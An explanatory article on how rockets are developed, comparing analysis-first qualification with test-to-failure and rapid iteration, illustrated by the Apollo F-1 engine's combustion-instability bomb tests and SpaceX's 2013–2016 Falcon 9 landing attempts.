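# Test-to-failure and rapid iteration in rocket and spacecraft development

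## Why rockets fail and two ways to find the faults

A launch vehicle is a rocket that carries a payload, such as a satellite or a crew capsule, from the ground into orbit. New launch vehicles fail often, and their builders have two main ways of finding the faults. In analysis-first development, engineers look for faults before the first flight through calculation, simulation, review and ground qualification (formal tests that hardware must pass before it may fly). In test to failure, they load or run hardware until it breaks to learn where and how it breaks. Test to failure usually goes together with rapid iteration, in which engineers repeat short cycles of building, flying, finding the fault and changing the design. They fly prototypes that they are prepared to lose and that no customer depends on. SpaceX, the American company behind the Falcon 9 and Starship rockets, is the best-known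 user of rapid iteration, while the Space Launch System of NASA, the US space agency, is the usual example of analysis-first development.

### How a two-stage rocket reaches orbit

A rocket engine throws gas out of one end at high speed, and the reaction pushes the vehicle the other way. A jet engine does much the same with air it draws in, so it cannot work in space, as NASA's *Rockets Educator Guide* (2012) explains. A rocket has to carry its own oxygen. In a liquid-fuelled vehicle, each stage has two large tanks, typically one of liquid oxygen at about minus 183 °C and one of kerosene, methane or liquid hydrogen.

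The engine needs these liquids at very high pressure. Most launch vehicles keep the tanks at a few bars (a bar is roughly air pressure at sea level) and use pumps to raise the pressure. Gas could instead push the liquids out of the tanks, but tanks that could withstand the pressure needed would be far too heavy for a large rocket. The Space Shuttle's main engines burned a little of the propellant to drive their pumps, which spun at more than 30,000 revolutions per minute and raised the pressure to more than 480 bar, according to *Rockets and Launch Vehicles*, a textbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Fuel and oxygen burn in the combustion chamber, and the hot gas speeds up through a narrow throat and a widening nozzle. Valves control every flow, and sensors measure pressure and temperature along the way and send their readings to the ground as telemetry.

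Each event in a flight depends on the one before. The first stage lifts the whole vehicle through the thick air while a guidance computer compares the measured path with the planned one and swivels the engines to correct any difference. After two or three minutes the first stage runs low on propellant and its engines shut down. Latches open, pushers force the stages apart, and the second stage lights its engine in near vacuum. The fairing, a shell around the payload, splits and falls away. The second stage burns until it reaches orbital speed, shuts down and releases the payload.

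Anything that has to come back intact must also survive reentry. It has to lose all its speed, mostly by heating the air in front of it, while keeping a controlled angle and relying on a shield for protection. Astronaut Don Pettit warns in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Tyranny and Power of Rocket Travel* that any disturbance to a carefully engineered entry can tear the spacecraft apart.

### Why margins are thin

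An equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903 governs how much of a rocket can be anything other than propellant:

Δv = C ln(m_initial / m_final)

Here Δv is the change in velocity, C is the exhaust speed, and the two masses are the vehicle's mass before and after the burn. Engineers usually state C as specific impulse, which is C divided by the acceleration of gravity, measured in seconds. Lecture notes from Virginia Tech list a specific impulse of 310 seconds for oxygen with kerosene and 455 seconds for oxygen with hydrogen.

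A single-stage rocket with an average specific impulse of 350 seconds has an exhaust speed of 3.43 kilometres per second. Reaching low orbit takes about 9.3 kilometres per second, including allowances for drag, gravity and some manoeuvring, according to *Rocket Equation*, a post on the New Mars forum. The rocket's mass at liftoff must therefore be e^(9.3/3.43), or about 15, times its mass after burning its propellant. If it weighs 500 tonnes at liftoff, 467 tonnes must be propellant, which leaves 33 tonnes for tanks, engines, computers and payload. If the empty rocket weighs a tenth as much as its propellant, roughly the ratio achieved by the upper stages of the Apollo programme's Saturn V, it weighs 47 tonnes and cannot reach orbit even without a payload.

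Dropping empty stages on the way up solves the problem. If two stages each supply half of the velocity change, on the same assumptions, the first burns 371 tonnes of propellant and drops 37 tonnes of empty stage. The second burns 68 tonnes, leaving 7 tonnes of empty stage and about 17 tonnes of payload. That payload is 3.4 percent of the liftoff mass, and working orbital rockets deliver between 1 and 5 percent.

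By the same arithmetic, engineers cannot simply make everything stronger. If they doubled the weight of the empty stages for safety, the payload would fall from 17 tonnes to 6. Fuel and load together make up about half of a modern airliner's takeoff weight, but about nine tenths of an orbital rocket's. The remaining tenth, which includes the pumps, has to hold cryogenic liquids and survive the flight with little strength to spare.

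More stages would save more mass, but each one can fail. If every stage works with probability R, an n-stage rocket works with probability Rⁿ, and each success takes 1/Rⁿ launches on average. *Multistage Rocket Optimization, Geophysics, and the Spacefaring Envelope of Habitable Super-Earths* (2026) shows from this that another stage is worth adding only if it cuts the launch mass by a larger fraction than one stage's chance of failing. If each stage works 98 percent of the time, a third stage has to cut the launch mass by more than 2 percent.

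### Why faults stay hidden until flight

*Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5 percent of orbital launches still fail, a rate that has not improved significantly in fifty years. The rate can be lower in a single year. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* lists eight failures in 259 attempts, about 3 percent. Both figures combine old and new rockets, and new rockets fail much more often.

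How much more often new rockets fail than established ones depends on what counts as new. Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable*, from around 2013, reports that half of the first flights of brand-new designs since 1990 ended in loss. The share since 2000 was three in ten, but that covers only ten flights. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, also counted heavily modified versions of existing rockets and left out inexperienced builders. They found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights, or about one in ten.

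Cross and Vesely, who worked for NASA, wanted to know why official risk estimates for new rockets were so much lower than this record. The usual method, probabilistic risk assessment, combines the failure chances of the parts. Its inputs describe a mature vehicle whose early flights have already exposed the common faults. It omits or underestimates the risk from design errors, bad installation, misjudged flight conditions and faults that only a test of the entire system would reveal. They estimated that a hypothetical two-stage rocket with five liquid engines and two solid boosters would have a one in seven chance of failure on its first flight, and a one in 75 chance after ten flights without a failure.

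Rockets often fail because of interactions between their parts. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) examined 795 American orbital launches from 1980 to 2015, including 52 launch vehicle failures. In 23 of the failures, the problem became obvious in an engine or motor, but only ten of those had started there. Nine had started in the tanks, feed lines and pressurization system, three in the electronics or software and one in guidance. For example, an electronics fault that briefly cuts power can look from the ground like an engine failure. An engine that has passed every test on its own stand can still fail this way, because the stand supplies it with clean propellant and steady power. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth Analysis*, a technical guide from a reliability-software vendor, notes that interaction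 failures in any system may not appear until the subsystems are joined.

Ground tests also miss conditions that exist only in flight. A nozzle works best when its exhaust leaves at the pressure of the surrounding air, which falls to nearly zero during the ascent. Engineers can run an engine in a vacuum chamber, shake a tank or chill a valve, but no test stand applies acceleration, vibration, airflow, heating, vacuum and weightlessness to a whole rocket in the right order. In Cross and Vesely's data, upper-stage engines, which have to light in near vacuum, failed in 3 of 148 uses, and first-stage engines failed in 2 of 203. The higher failure rate for upper-stage engines is expected, but the counts are too small to prove a real difference.

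A rocket that explodes one minute into flight yields no information about stage separation, second-stage ignition or reentry. If a separation system has a fault that occurs in one flight in ten, five flights that all reach separation have a 41 percent chance of exposing it. If three of the five fail earlier, the chance drops to 19 percent. A rarer fault, occurring in one flight in fifty, has only a 10 percent chance of appearing in five complete flights.

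Many faults arise outside the design. Go and colleagues classed 48 percent of the 52 failures as process errors, meaning mistakes in manufacturing, assembly, inspection, repair or software, and 35 percent as design errors. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in a NASA report on past launch failures, likewise found that faulty human interactions were the main root causes and that weak components mattered less. Both methods can miss such faults. Even a perfect calculation cannot reveal a valve that someone fitted backwards, and a successful flight does not show that the next vehicle was assembled correctly.

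### Analysis-first development

In idealized linear development, engineers first set the requirements for payload, orbit and acceptable risk. They then calculate loads, temperatures and flows, simulate the flight, and design parts with a stated margin over the worst case. Review boards check the work. Factories build test articles, and engineers qualify components, then assemblies, then whole stages. This testing often ends with a static fire, in which the engines run while the stage stays bolted down. The vehicle flies only after these steps, and its builders expect it to work. *Leading Practices* (2023), a US Government Accountability Office study of product development, describes this pattern as linear, with requirements complete at the start and managers measuring progress against a fixed cost, schedule and performance baseline.

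This method uses few complete vehicles but a lot of skilled labour, and analysts, reviewers, inspectors and test crews must be paid for years before anything flies. Each piece of hardware is also expensive, because its cost rises exponentially with the reliability required of it, according to *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023). Faults found late cost the most to fix, since fixing them may require changes to parts that have already passed qualification.

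Cross and Vesely quantify the benefit of a strong assurance programme by crediting it as equivalent to flight experience, up to ten flights if it removes every latent defect. In their worked example, this credit lowers the first-flight risk from about 13 percent to about 9 percent. But the amount of credit is a matter of judgement, and in the example all of it goes to boosters, upper-stage engines and steering gear that have already flown on other rockets. New engines, new software and the new separation system get none, so even this analysis-first estimate depends on earlier flights.

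### Test to failure and rapid iteration

The engineering method behind rapid iteration is older than today's rocket companies. The US Department of Defense has long used it under the name "test, analyze and fix", and the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes the steps. A team tests the system, records the failures and traces each one to a root cause. It decides which causes are worth fixing and changes the design, the manufacturing or the operating procedure. Then it tests again to see whether the fix worked and whether it introduced a new fault. In rocketry, the system under test is often a complete vehicle in flight, which the team may not recover.

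Gains come quickly at first, because the faults that strike most often are also the likeliest to appear in the first few tests. They then slow down. The model that the Pentagon uses most gives the failure rate after a total test time T as

λ(T) = μβT^(β−1)

where μ sets the scale and β is below 1 if the system is improving. With β at one half, a team has to quadruple its total testing to halve the failure rate. The curve holds only while the tests stay alike. If engineers fix the faults that appear in the cold and then test in the heat, measured reliability can go down although the design has improved, and the Council warns that laboratory results can look considerably better than results in the field.

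Advocates add that flying teaches the people as well as the design. *Approaches to lowering the cost of large space telescopes* (*Approaches to lowering the cost of large space telescopes* (2023)) 

reports that fewer than 30 percent of missions with CubeSats, small standardized satellites, succeed in full, and that the rate rises significantly once a team has launched several. Part of that rise may be selection, since teams that do badly tend not to get several launches.

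Repeated flights help most if the vehicle stays largely the same. The Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that advises the US government on launches, ranks experience with a vehicle family among the strongest influences on launch reliability. Go and colleagues pooled data on all American rockets and saw no obvious improvement in reliability over 35 years. They suspect that constant updates had turned each family into a series of dissimilar vehicles. A team that changes its rocket after every flight therefore risks adding new faults as it fixes the known ones.

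Each cycle of this method can consume a vehicle, its engines and propellant, and sometimes part of the launch pad. The developer needs a factory that can build the next vehicle while engineers are still studying the last one, so production workers and test crews make up a larger share of the payroll and review boards a smaller one. Flight data come early, but the slowest of three steps (building, diagnosis and permission to fly again) sets the pace, and nobody can predict how many cycles the developer will need.

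Companies can iterate without destroying hardware. GAO studied 14 successful companies, including SpaceX, and found that they let requirements evolve through repeated cycles of design, validation and production. One company simulated overloading an industrial motor drive until it exploded. A physical test would have destroyed the prototype. Danfoss, which makes power equipment, told GAO that its products took an average of under 20 months to reach the market in 2021, down from more than 35 months four years earlier. GAO chose these companies for their success and relied largely on their own accounts, so the study is better evidence of what they do than of whether iteration made them successful.

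### What has to hold

Every programme mixes the two methods. Rapid iterators simulate flights and static-fire engines before launch, and analysis-first programmes deliberately break tanks and engines on test stands. The two kinds of programme differ in how many faults they discover only in flight, and in how much they lose with each discovery.

Six conditions may be necessary for losing vehicles to be the cheaper way to learn. The vehicles are cheap enough to lose, nobody is aboard, and any damage stays away from people and property outside the programme. Engineers can work out the cause of a failure from telemetry or wreckage. The tests resemble the vehicle's intended use. After each loss, the developer still has the time and money for another try.

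## Setting off bombs inside the F-1 engine

Apollo, NASA's programme to land astronauts on the Moon, had a reputation for caution but relied on test to failure for its largest engine, the F-1. Five F-1s powered the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, each producing about 690 tonnes of thrust, ten times as much as the largest engine in production when work on the F-1 began. Rocketdyne, which built the F-1, lost several engines on test stands to a fault that appeared in only some firings. Its engineers then deliberately triggered the fault by exploding small charges inside running engines.

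### How a pressure wave destroys an engine

Combustion instability is an oscillation in chamber pressure that the burning propellant sustains. In the F-1, the injector was a metal plate about a metre across that closed the top of the combustion chamber. Jets of kerosene and liquid oxygen left rings of small holes in the plate and collided in twos and threes, breaking into droplets. The droplets evaporated, mixed and burned, the oxygen within about 8 centimetres of the plate and the kerosene within about 25.

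A flame of this size never burns evenly. When one patch burns slightly faster than the rest, the pressure there rises, and a wave crosses the chamber and bounces off the wall. As the wave passes, it compresses the gas and blows it sideways across the propellant droplets. The droplets break up, evaporate and mix faster, so more propellant burns where the pressure is already high, which adds energy to the wave. The wave grows if it gains more energy on each pass than it loses to friction and through the open nozzle.

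In the F-1, the wave usually ran around the chamber wall about 500 times a second, so one lap took two milliseconds. If it grew 20 percent stronger on each lap, it would be about six times as strong after 20 milliseconds. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) gathers the engine's test records into one database and reports pressure swings of about 150 percent of the mean chamber pressure with one early injector and 400 percent with another.

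Rocketdyne's engineers suspected before the first engine test that the F-1's size would make its combustion unstable. A pressure wave has farther to travel in a wider chamber, so its frequency is lower, and burning that reacts too slowly to follow the wave in a small engine may keep up with it in a large one. The engineers did not know which injector would work, and they based the first ones on the E-1, which had a fifth of the thrust. Between January 1959 and May 1960 they ran 44 tests with full-size, heavily built hardware, and 20 became unstable without an outside trigger.

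*Remembering the Giants* (Fisher and Rahman, 2009) includes a lecture by Robert Biggs, a lead development engineer on the F-1, explaining why the demonstration tests misled the company. Each test burned fully for only about half a second before the propellant ran out. After some early instability that nobody properly understood, the tests ran smoothly, and the engineers concluded that the design was probably stable. Biggs concedes that the tests could reveal an engine that was always unstable but not one that was only occasionally unstable.

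Engineers could not predict from theory whether an injector would be stable. They would have had to calculate how jets break up, how droplets travel and evaporate, and how the vapours mix and burn in turbulent flow, all while a wave passes through. These processes differ widely in speed and size, and each affects the others. In the 1950s, research on them was still at an early stage. Engineers could base the shape of the chamber and nozzle on earlier engines with some confidence, so they concentrated on the injector, which they had to improve by experiment.

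### Lost engines and Project First

The complete engine first ran in May 1961. For a year, other problems held it to about two thirds of its planned thrust. It went unstable seven times in that year, in roughly one firing in ten, but an automatic cutoff stopped those firings, apparently before they did any damage. At full thrust the instabilities were more violent. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2021) dates the first destructive one to 28 June 1962. It tore off both fuel lines, and the engine burned up in the oxygen that kept flowing. Biggs counts eleven damaging episodes in this period, three of which destroyed the engine.

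An expert committee began meeting in July 1962, and in October NASA and Rocketdyne started an all-out effort to solve the problem. The effort is called Project First in Rocketdyne's *Project First, F-1 Combustion Stability Program Report*, written at the time, and in Oefelein and Yang's review, but Biggs and McCutcheon call it Project Go. It ran until September 1966 and accounted for about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the F-1's development.

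The engineers tried 14 basic patterns of injector holes and 15 layouts of baffles, which are metal blades that divide the injector face into compartments. McCutcheon gives a total of 210 injector designs, apparently 14 multiplied by 15, but the table in Oefelein and Yang lists only 32 combinations of pattern and baffle. One combination took 1,307 tests, about two thirds of all the tests, while many others had fewer than five. Project First therefore used most of its firings to refine that one promising combination by changing the size, angle and position of its holes.

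The losses were tolerable because they happened on the ground. According to Biggs, the worst instabilities blew off the propellant supply lines, and the damage to test stands was mostly to wiring and similar items. Diagnosing the instabilities took a larger effort, and a Rocketdyne phone book from the period listed 35 people in a group that worked only on the stability of the main injector.

Failures in the oxygen pump destroyed four more engines, all between 107 and 111 seconds into a firing. Fire usually destroyed the evidence of the cause. In November 1963 an engine failed without burning, and engineers found a vane broken off the impeller, the spinning wheel that drives the oxygen outward. They had scaled the impeller up from a smaller pump, and its larger vanes bore much larger loads. Rocketdyne strengthened the vanes and retired test impellers after 3,500 seconds of running. No flight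 engine ever ran for more than 800 seconds. The fix worked, although two investigations could not explain the timing of the failures and put it down to coincidence.

### The bomb test

By the third year of engine testing, the F-1 no longer went unstable on its own, but nobody knew how rare the instability had become. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fault occurs in less than one firing in a hundred, engineers need about 300 firings without it, and they have to start counting again after any significant design change.

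To disturb the combustion, Rocketdyne's engineers mounted an explosive charge of 13.5 grains, a little under one gram, at the side of the chamber in a 15-centimetre heat-resistant case. The charge went off within about a second of the engine reaching full thrust and disturbed the chamber pressure by about 100 percent of its mean value of 78 bar. Sensors then recorded the damping time, which is how long the oscillation took to die out. According to a popular NASA account based on the memories of the F-1's manager, Sonny Morea, the bomb was in the centre of the engine and went off at ignition, but the test records support the side mounting and the later moment.

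The engineers used damping time as the pass criterion and tightened the limit as the design improved. In the flight rating tests of late 1964, the oscillation had to die out within 100 milliseconds, and three engine tests met that limit. In the same quarter, Rocketdyne bombed the new injector 14 times in separate component tests and recorded damping times from 8 to more than 400 milliseconds. For final qualification, the limit was 45 milliseconds, or about 22 cycles of the wave.

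Every firing with a bomb gave a damping time, so a few firings were enough to compare two designs. The engineers once set off nine bombs in each of two injectors that were identical except that one had a second fuel ring behind its face. The average damping time was 40 milliseconds with the ring and 108 without it. If they had waited for instabilities to occur on their own, they might have seen none in either injector.

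The injector that Rocketdyne chose in June 1963 ran for 11,040 seconds without becoming unstable on its own, slightly longer than the combined burn time of all the F-1s that later flew. But when engineers set off bombs in it, it did not reliably recover. If they had relied only on firings without bombs, they could have accepted an injector that one unusual disturbance might have destroyed.

A single bomb test could also be misleading, since one injector took from 10 to 530 milliseconds to recover after identical charges. *Combustion Stability Rating Techniques* (Combs, Hoehn and Webb, 1966) compared bombs, guns that fired a blast into the chamber, and jets of inert gas as ways of disturbing a small test engine. The size and casing of the charge predicted the height of the first pressure wave, but whether the engine then recovered was random. The gas jets caused no pressure disturbance. The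 test engine burned different propellants at much lower pressure, so the result may not apply to the F-1 in detail, but it is a good reason to repeat the test many times.

A bomb test measures only how well an engine recovers from instability. The first injector with baffles had weaker oscillations than the same design without them, but it went unstable on its own more often. The engineers therefore had to track both how often instability started and how quickly it stopped.

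### How the injector changed and what it cost

Baffles were the most visible change. In the flight version, blades 7.6 centimetres high divided the injector face into 13 compartments and obstructed the sideways flow of gas next to it. In the early comparison, baffles cut the pressure swings from about 150 to 65 percent of the mean. No injector without baffles recovered from a bomb, whatever its hole pattern. Morea credits the baffles with solving the problem, but the first baffled design never recovered either, in 39 tests. Adding more blades did not consistently shorten the damping time, and since most of the burning took place beyond the blade tips, Oefelein and Yang could offer only hypotheses about how the baffles worked.

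The other changes moved the burning farther from the injector face or altered it near the baffles. Engineers widened the fuel holes while keeping the flow rate the same, so the fuel came out more slowly and formed larger droplets. These took longer to evaporate and burned farther from the injector face, where the wave had less effect on them. Engineers also reduced the angle of the fuel jets from 20 to 15 degrees, so the fuel jets met farther downstream than the oxygen jets did. With this angle and slower fuel jets, the average damping time fell from 183 to 27 milliseconds. They also tilted the oxygen jets beside the baffles away from the blades, which cut a typical damping time from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13. Oefelein and Yang consider this the most important single improvement in the flight rating injector.

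The baffles made combustion more stable but at first lowered performance. The fuel that cooled them burned poorly, and the baffled injector reached a specific impulse of 252 seconds, compared with 261 for the flat injector and a requirement of 260. The managers chose the baffled injector anyway because it was less likely to wreck an engine. A sloping ring around the edge of the injector, which had cured instability in the E-1, damped the oscillations from every bomb within 20 milliseconds but lowered the specific impulse to 239 seconds.

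Most of the loss turned out to be recoverable, as the figures from Oefelein and Yang show.

| Injector | Average damping time | Specific impulse | Share of fuel used to cool the chamber wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baffled design, 1962 | never recovered | 252 s | 9.6% |
| Preliminary flight rating, 1963 | 108 ms | 256.5 s | 10.9% |
| Flight rating, 1964–65 | 46 ms | 264.5 s | 4.6% |
| Flight qualification, 1965–66 | within the 45 ms limit | 265.4 s | 3.2% |

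The later injectors used much less fuel as a cooling film along the wall and spread the propellants more evenly. The final engine's specific impulse exceeded the original requirement by about 5 seconds but was still well below the design's theoretical maximum of about 287 seconds. Engineers also ran the engine at thrusts from about 545 to 820 tonnes, and it damped oscillations fastest near the thrust planned for flight.

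### The flight record

Between 1967 and 1973, 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn Vs, and none had a combustion instability or any other failure. Even with no failures in 65 uses, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a first stage with five engines would lose at least one in about a fifth of its flights. The ground tests are stronger evidence of reliability. Rocketdyne declared in advance which firings would count, and it ran the equivalent of 336 of them without a failure, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate below 1 percent per engine.

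Before flight, each production engine also ran for 40 seconds for calibration, 165 seconds for a full-mission test, and then 125 seconds in a group of five on its flight stage. The engines of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, flew without being fired individually first. In one of the Saturn stage tests, fuel leaked and caught fire because a mechanic had fitted a hydraulic line over a cover left on the port, and two engines were lost. Bomb tests of the injector could not have found this mistake, and Biggs believes the stage test probably prevented a disaster in flight.

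A test stand was unusually well suited to studying combustion instability, which depends mainly on what happens inside the chamber. First-stage engines light at sea level, so the air pressure and propellant supply on a stand are nearly the same as on the launch pad.

### Theory, simulation and the bomb

Theory helped guide Project First's injector changes but could not identify which design would succeed. Experiments at Princeton University had suggested that sprays burning close to the injector face sustain a spinning wave. That idea led to the wider fuel holes, the first change after which the F-1 began to recover from bombs. Other predictions failed. After some bombs, the pressure surged repeatedly once the first oscillation had died away. In late 1964 a Rocketdyne model indicated that a pressure drop of about 26 bar on the oxygen side would stop these surges. Engineers modified an injector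 to reach 24 bar, but the surges persisted. Oefelein and Yang attribute them mainly to excess cooling fuel on the chamber wall, which the bomb's wave threw into the flame. Cutting that fuel made the surges much rarer.

In 1993 Oefelein and Yang still considered full-scale engine tests the largest and most reliable source of data for designing stable engines. Their review predates three decades of growth in computing power, so it cannot show how far simulation has since reduced the number of test firings. Engineers can use simulation to rule out poor injectors before building them and to suggest why a wave grows. Bomb tests measure whether a particular piece of hardware, with its actual holes and welds, recovers from a large disturbance, and engineers need those measurements to check the simulation.

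## Falcon 9 landing attempts, 2013 to 2016

Rocketdyne could study combustion with the F-1 bolted to a stand, but no stand can reproduce a rocket stage falling from 80 kilometres up, so SpaceX had to learn to land the first stage of its Falcon 9 by flying it. The Falcon 9 is a two-stage rocket with nine kerosene engines at its base. Between September 2013 and August 2016, SpaceX tried 16 times to bring a first stage down under engine power, five times over open water and 11 times on a ship or a landing pad. It recovered six. All 16 flights were launches for paying customers, and every one put its payload into orbit.

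### Why a crash cost so little

A rocket's first stage has done its job once it separates. Popular Science's *SpaceX's Falcon 9 Rocket Slams Into Autonomous Drone Ship* explains that before these landing attempts, most of a rocket's body broke up or sank after each launch, and companies had to build a new one every time. The first stage accounts for about 60 percent of the price of an unrecovered Falcon 9, and the customer's payment covered it. If the stage crashed while trying to land, SpaceX lost hardware it would have lost anyway.

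Soon after the first two crashes on a ship, Scientific American reported that SpaceX had close to fifty launches booked, worth nearly $5 billion, or about $100 million each. Each landing test began only after the stages had separated, so a failed landing could not harm the payload.

The landing tests put SpaceX's landing legs, fins and recovery ship at risk, and they required the company to hold back propellant for the descent. Propellant was the main constraint. Launching communications satellites to high orbits often took all of it, so SpaceX skipped the test on those flights. SpaceX attempted landing tests on seven of the 12 Falcon 9 flights from September 2013 to mid-April 2015. Marco Caceres, a space analyst, told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, faced little downside in trying.

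SpaceX tested landings on paid missions, so it could not arrange the tests from easy to hard. The payload and its orbit determined how fast the first stage was travelling at separation.

### Parachutes and short hops

On the first two Falcon 9 flights, in 2010, SpaceX fitted the first stage with parachutes, but both stages broke up on reentry before the parachutes opened. The company then switched to landing under engine power and practised at low altitude in McGregor, Texas. Grasshopper, a converted first-stage test article, landed safely on all eight of its flights between September 2012 and October 2013. Its successor, F9R Dev1, landed four times in 2014 and let engineers test steering fins for the first time, at low speed. SpaceX lost it on its fifth flight that August.

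Lars Blackmore ran the work on Falcon 9 entry, descent and landing from 2011 to 2018. His team developed the precision landing technology for both the test vehicles and the Falcon 9, according to *Lars Blackmore*, a short biography from AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' society. The test vehicles' hops let the team rehearse the last seconds of a landing, but only customer flights could test reentry, when the stage has to relight its engines into air rushing past at several times the speed of sound.

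### How the stage gets back

At separation the stage is travelling at 1,300 metres per second or more. Small nitrogen thrusters turn it around, and up to three engine burns follow. The boostback burn shortens the stage's flight away from the launch site or sends it back there. The entry burn, from about 70 to 40 kilometres up, slows the stage before it meets thicker air. Swivelling lattice panels called grid fins then steer it down, and the landing burn brings it to a stop.

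Blackmore's *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* treats the return as a problem of controlling errors. Winds push the rocket off its path on the way up and on the way down. The boostback burn is the first chance to correct the error, and the landing burn is the last. At least 99 percent of the possible trajectories must end inside the landing zone, which requires an accuracy of 10 metres for a ship and 30 metres for a pad ashore. The deck of the first ship was 52 metres wide and the stage's legs spanned 18 metres, so a centred landing left 17 metres on either side.

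During the landing burn, the flight computer has to find a path to the target in a fraction of a second. If it finds none, the stage crashes, and if it finds a wasteful one, the propellant may run out. Blackmore and others had already developed a method for Mars landings that was certain to find the best path in time. SpaceX's landing attempts drew heavily on this theory, but the company had to adapt it to Earth's atmosphere, which is 100 times denser than that of Mars, so aerodynamic forces dominate the problem.

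The stage must also reach zero speed just as it touches the ground. Large engines are hard to throttle down far enough to hover, and every second of hovering wastes propellant. If the engine's lowest thrust is still greater than the weight of the nearly empty stage, a stage that stops too high starts to climb, and the only way to bring it down is to cut the engine and let it fall.

The timing can be worked out for an invented but plausible case. Suppose the stage is falling at a steady 250 metres per second and the engine's thrust is twice the stage's weight. Half of the thrust holds the stage up, and the other half slows it by 9.8 metres per second every second. Ignoring drag and the weight of the propellant burned, stopping takes about 25 seconds and a height of

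h = v² / 2a = 250² / (2 × 9.8) ≈ 3,190 metres

If the engine lights half a second late, the stage is 125 metres too low and hits the ground at about 50 metres per second (180 kilometres per hour). If it lights half a second early, the stage stops 125 metres up, then falls when the engine cuts out and hits the ground at the same speed.

A real engine can vary its thrust, which makes the landing possible. In this example, 2 percent more thrust throughout the burn cancels the half-second delay, but a correction that starts when the stage is 200 metres up takes 31 percent more thrust. A slow valve can therefore ruin a landing that has gone well until the last few seconds.

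### Over water, 2013 and 2014

SpaceX gave the first test, on 29 September 2013, about a one in ten chance of success. Three engines relit and the stage survived reentry intact. The airflow then made it roll faster than its nitrogen thrusters could counter. The roll flung the fuel against the tank walls, and the single engine meant to slow the stage for touchdown shut down.

For the next test, engineers fitted more powerful thrusters, added landing legs and changed both burns. On 18 April 2014 the stage reached the Atlantic without spinning and at zero vertical speed. Its computers kept transmitting for eight seconds, until it toppled over, and rough seas then destroyed it. On 14 July another stage touched down softly, much nearer the coast, but its hull broke either as it fell over or before. The test of 21 September was the first with all three burns, but the stage ran out of liquid oxygen.

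Water landings were safe because there was nothing to hit, but they left SpaceX with only telemetry and no stage to inspect. The stages came down within about 10 kilometres of their targets, while landing on a ship required accuracy a thousand times better. SpaceX expected the grid fins to provide that accuracy.

### Two crashes and a landing, 2015

The first attempt to land on a ship, on 10 January 2015, applied lessons from the high-altitude flights and the Texas hops. The ship had no crew aboard. The Planetary Society's *SpaceX to Attempt First-Ever Ocean Barge Rocket Landing* (2014) put the odds of success at 50 percent. SatNews (2014) called that figure a best case and described the attempt as the first in a series. The stage reached the ship, but its fins ran out of hydraulic fluid before touchdown and it struck a corner of the deck. Musk reported that the ship was fine but some equipment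 on its deck needed replacing. Within days SpaceX was planning another attempt for the following month.

On 11 February, waves three storeys high prevented a landing on the ship, and one of the ship's four positioning thrusters had also failed, according to The Planetary Society's *Falcon 9 splashdown*. SpaceX guided the stage to open water instead. It came down upright within 10 metres of the target, which suggests that the fins worked throughout the descent.

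On 14 April a stage reached the deck upright, then fell over and exploded. Musk first blamed excess sideways speed, in a post that Gizmodo (2015) reproduced. He later traced the problem to a stuck engine valve, which made the control system react too slowly. The hydraulic problem had not returned, but the stage had got far enough into the landing to expose another fault.

SpaceX lost a Falcon 9 during its ascent in June and did not launch again until 21 December. That flight introduced a version with a larger fuel tank and more powerful engines. Its first stage flew back to Cape Canaveral and landed on a concrete pad in SpaceX's first attempt on land. It was the first time a stage that had launched a payload to orbit had landed upright under control. A ship is a much smaller target that also moves and rotates, as Musk wrote in a post quoted by NPR (2016), so the success did not show that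 the engineers had solved the ship landing.

Engineers could now examine a stage that had been through the whole flight. They found no damage, but when they fired its engines again in January 2016, the thrust of one outer engine fluctuated. Musk suspected that debris had got into it.

### Ship landings, 2016

On 17 January 2016 SpaceX launched a satellite from California. It had not received clearance in time to land the stage ashore, so it used a ship in the Pacific. The stage touched down gently, but the lock on one leg did not latch, and the stage fell over and exploded. Musk thought ice might have formed on the lock because of the humid air at launch. The previous attempts would not have exposed this fault, because no stage had stood on a ship long enough to depend on its leg locks.

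The next landing was much less likely to succeed. On 4 March the rocket carried its heaviest payload yet, a 5.3-tonne satellite, towards a high orbit, and the stage came back fast and with little propellant. It hit the ship hard, the fourth failure in four ship attempts. Fortune (2016) reported that Musk wrote he had not expected this landing to work because of the hot reentry, but that the next one had a good chance.

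On 8 April a stage landed on a ship in the Atlantic after launching cargo to the International Space Station. Costa-Roberts (2016), in *SpaceX pulls off first successful mid-ocean rocket landing*, attributes the success to four failed attempts and years of effort. The gentler mission also helped, because the stage was travelling at about 6,650 kilometres per hour at separation and had enough propellant left for a boostback burn.

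The 6 May landing was stronger evidence of progress because the stage separated at 8,350 kilometres per hour and made no boostback burn. SpaceX engineer John Federspiel said during the webcast that the stage had to absorb four times as much energy and eight times as much heating, and that the company did not expect success (PBS, 2016). Those ratios fit a stage arriving at twice the speed, if energy rises with the square of speed and heating with the cube.

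To save propellant and make fast returns possible, SpaceX used three engines for this landing burn instead of one. In the invented example above, three engines would stop the stage in about 5 seconds instead of 25, so gravity would have less time to accelerate it downward. The burn would use propellant equivalent to 300 metres per second of velocity change instead of 500, saving roughly 2 tonnes. But if the burn started half a second late, the stage would hit the deck at about 110 metres per second, compared with 50 for one engine.

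Another fast stage landed on 27 May but crushed a shock absorber in one leg and was left tilting. On 15 June one of the three landing engines delivered too little thrust, and the stage ran out of liquid oxygen just above the deck and crashed. Liquid oxygen had also run out in the water test of September 2014, and this was the only cause of failure that occurred twice in these tests. The two remaining attempts of 2016 succeeded, on land on 18 July and on a ship on 14 August.

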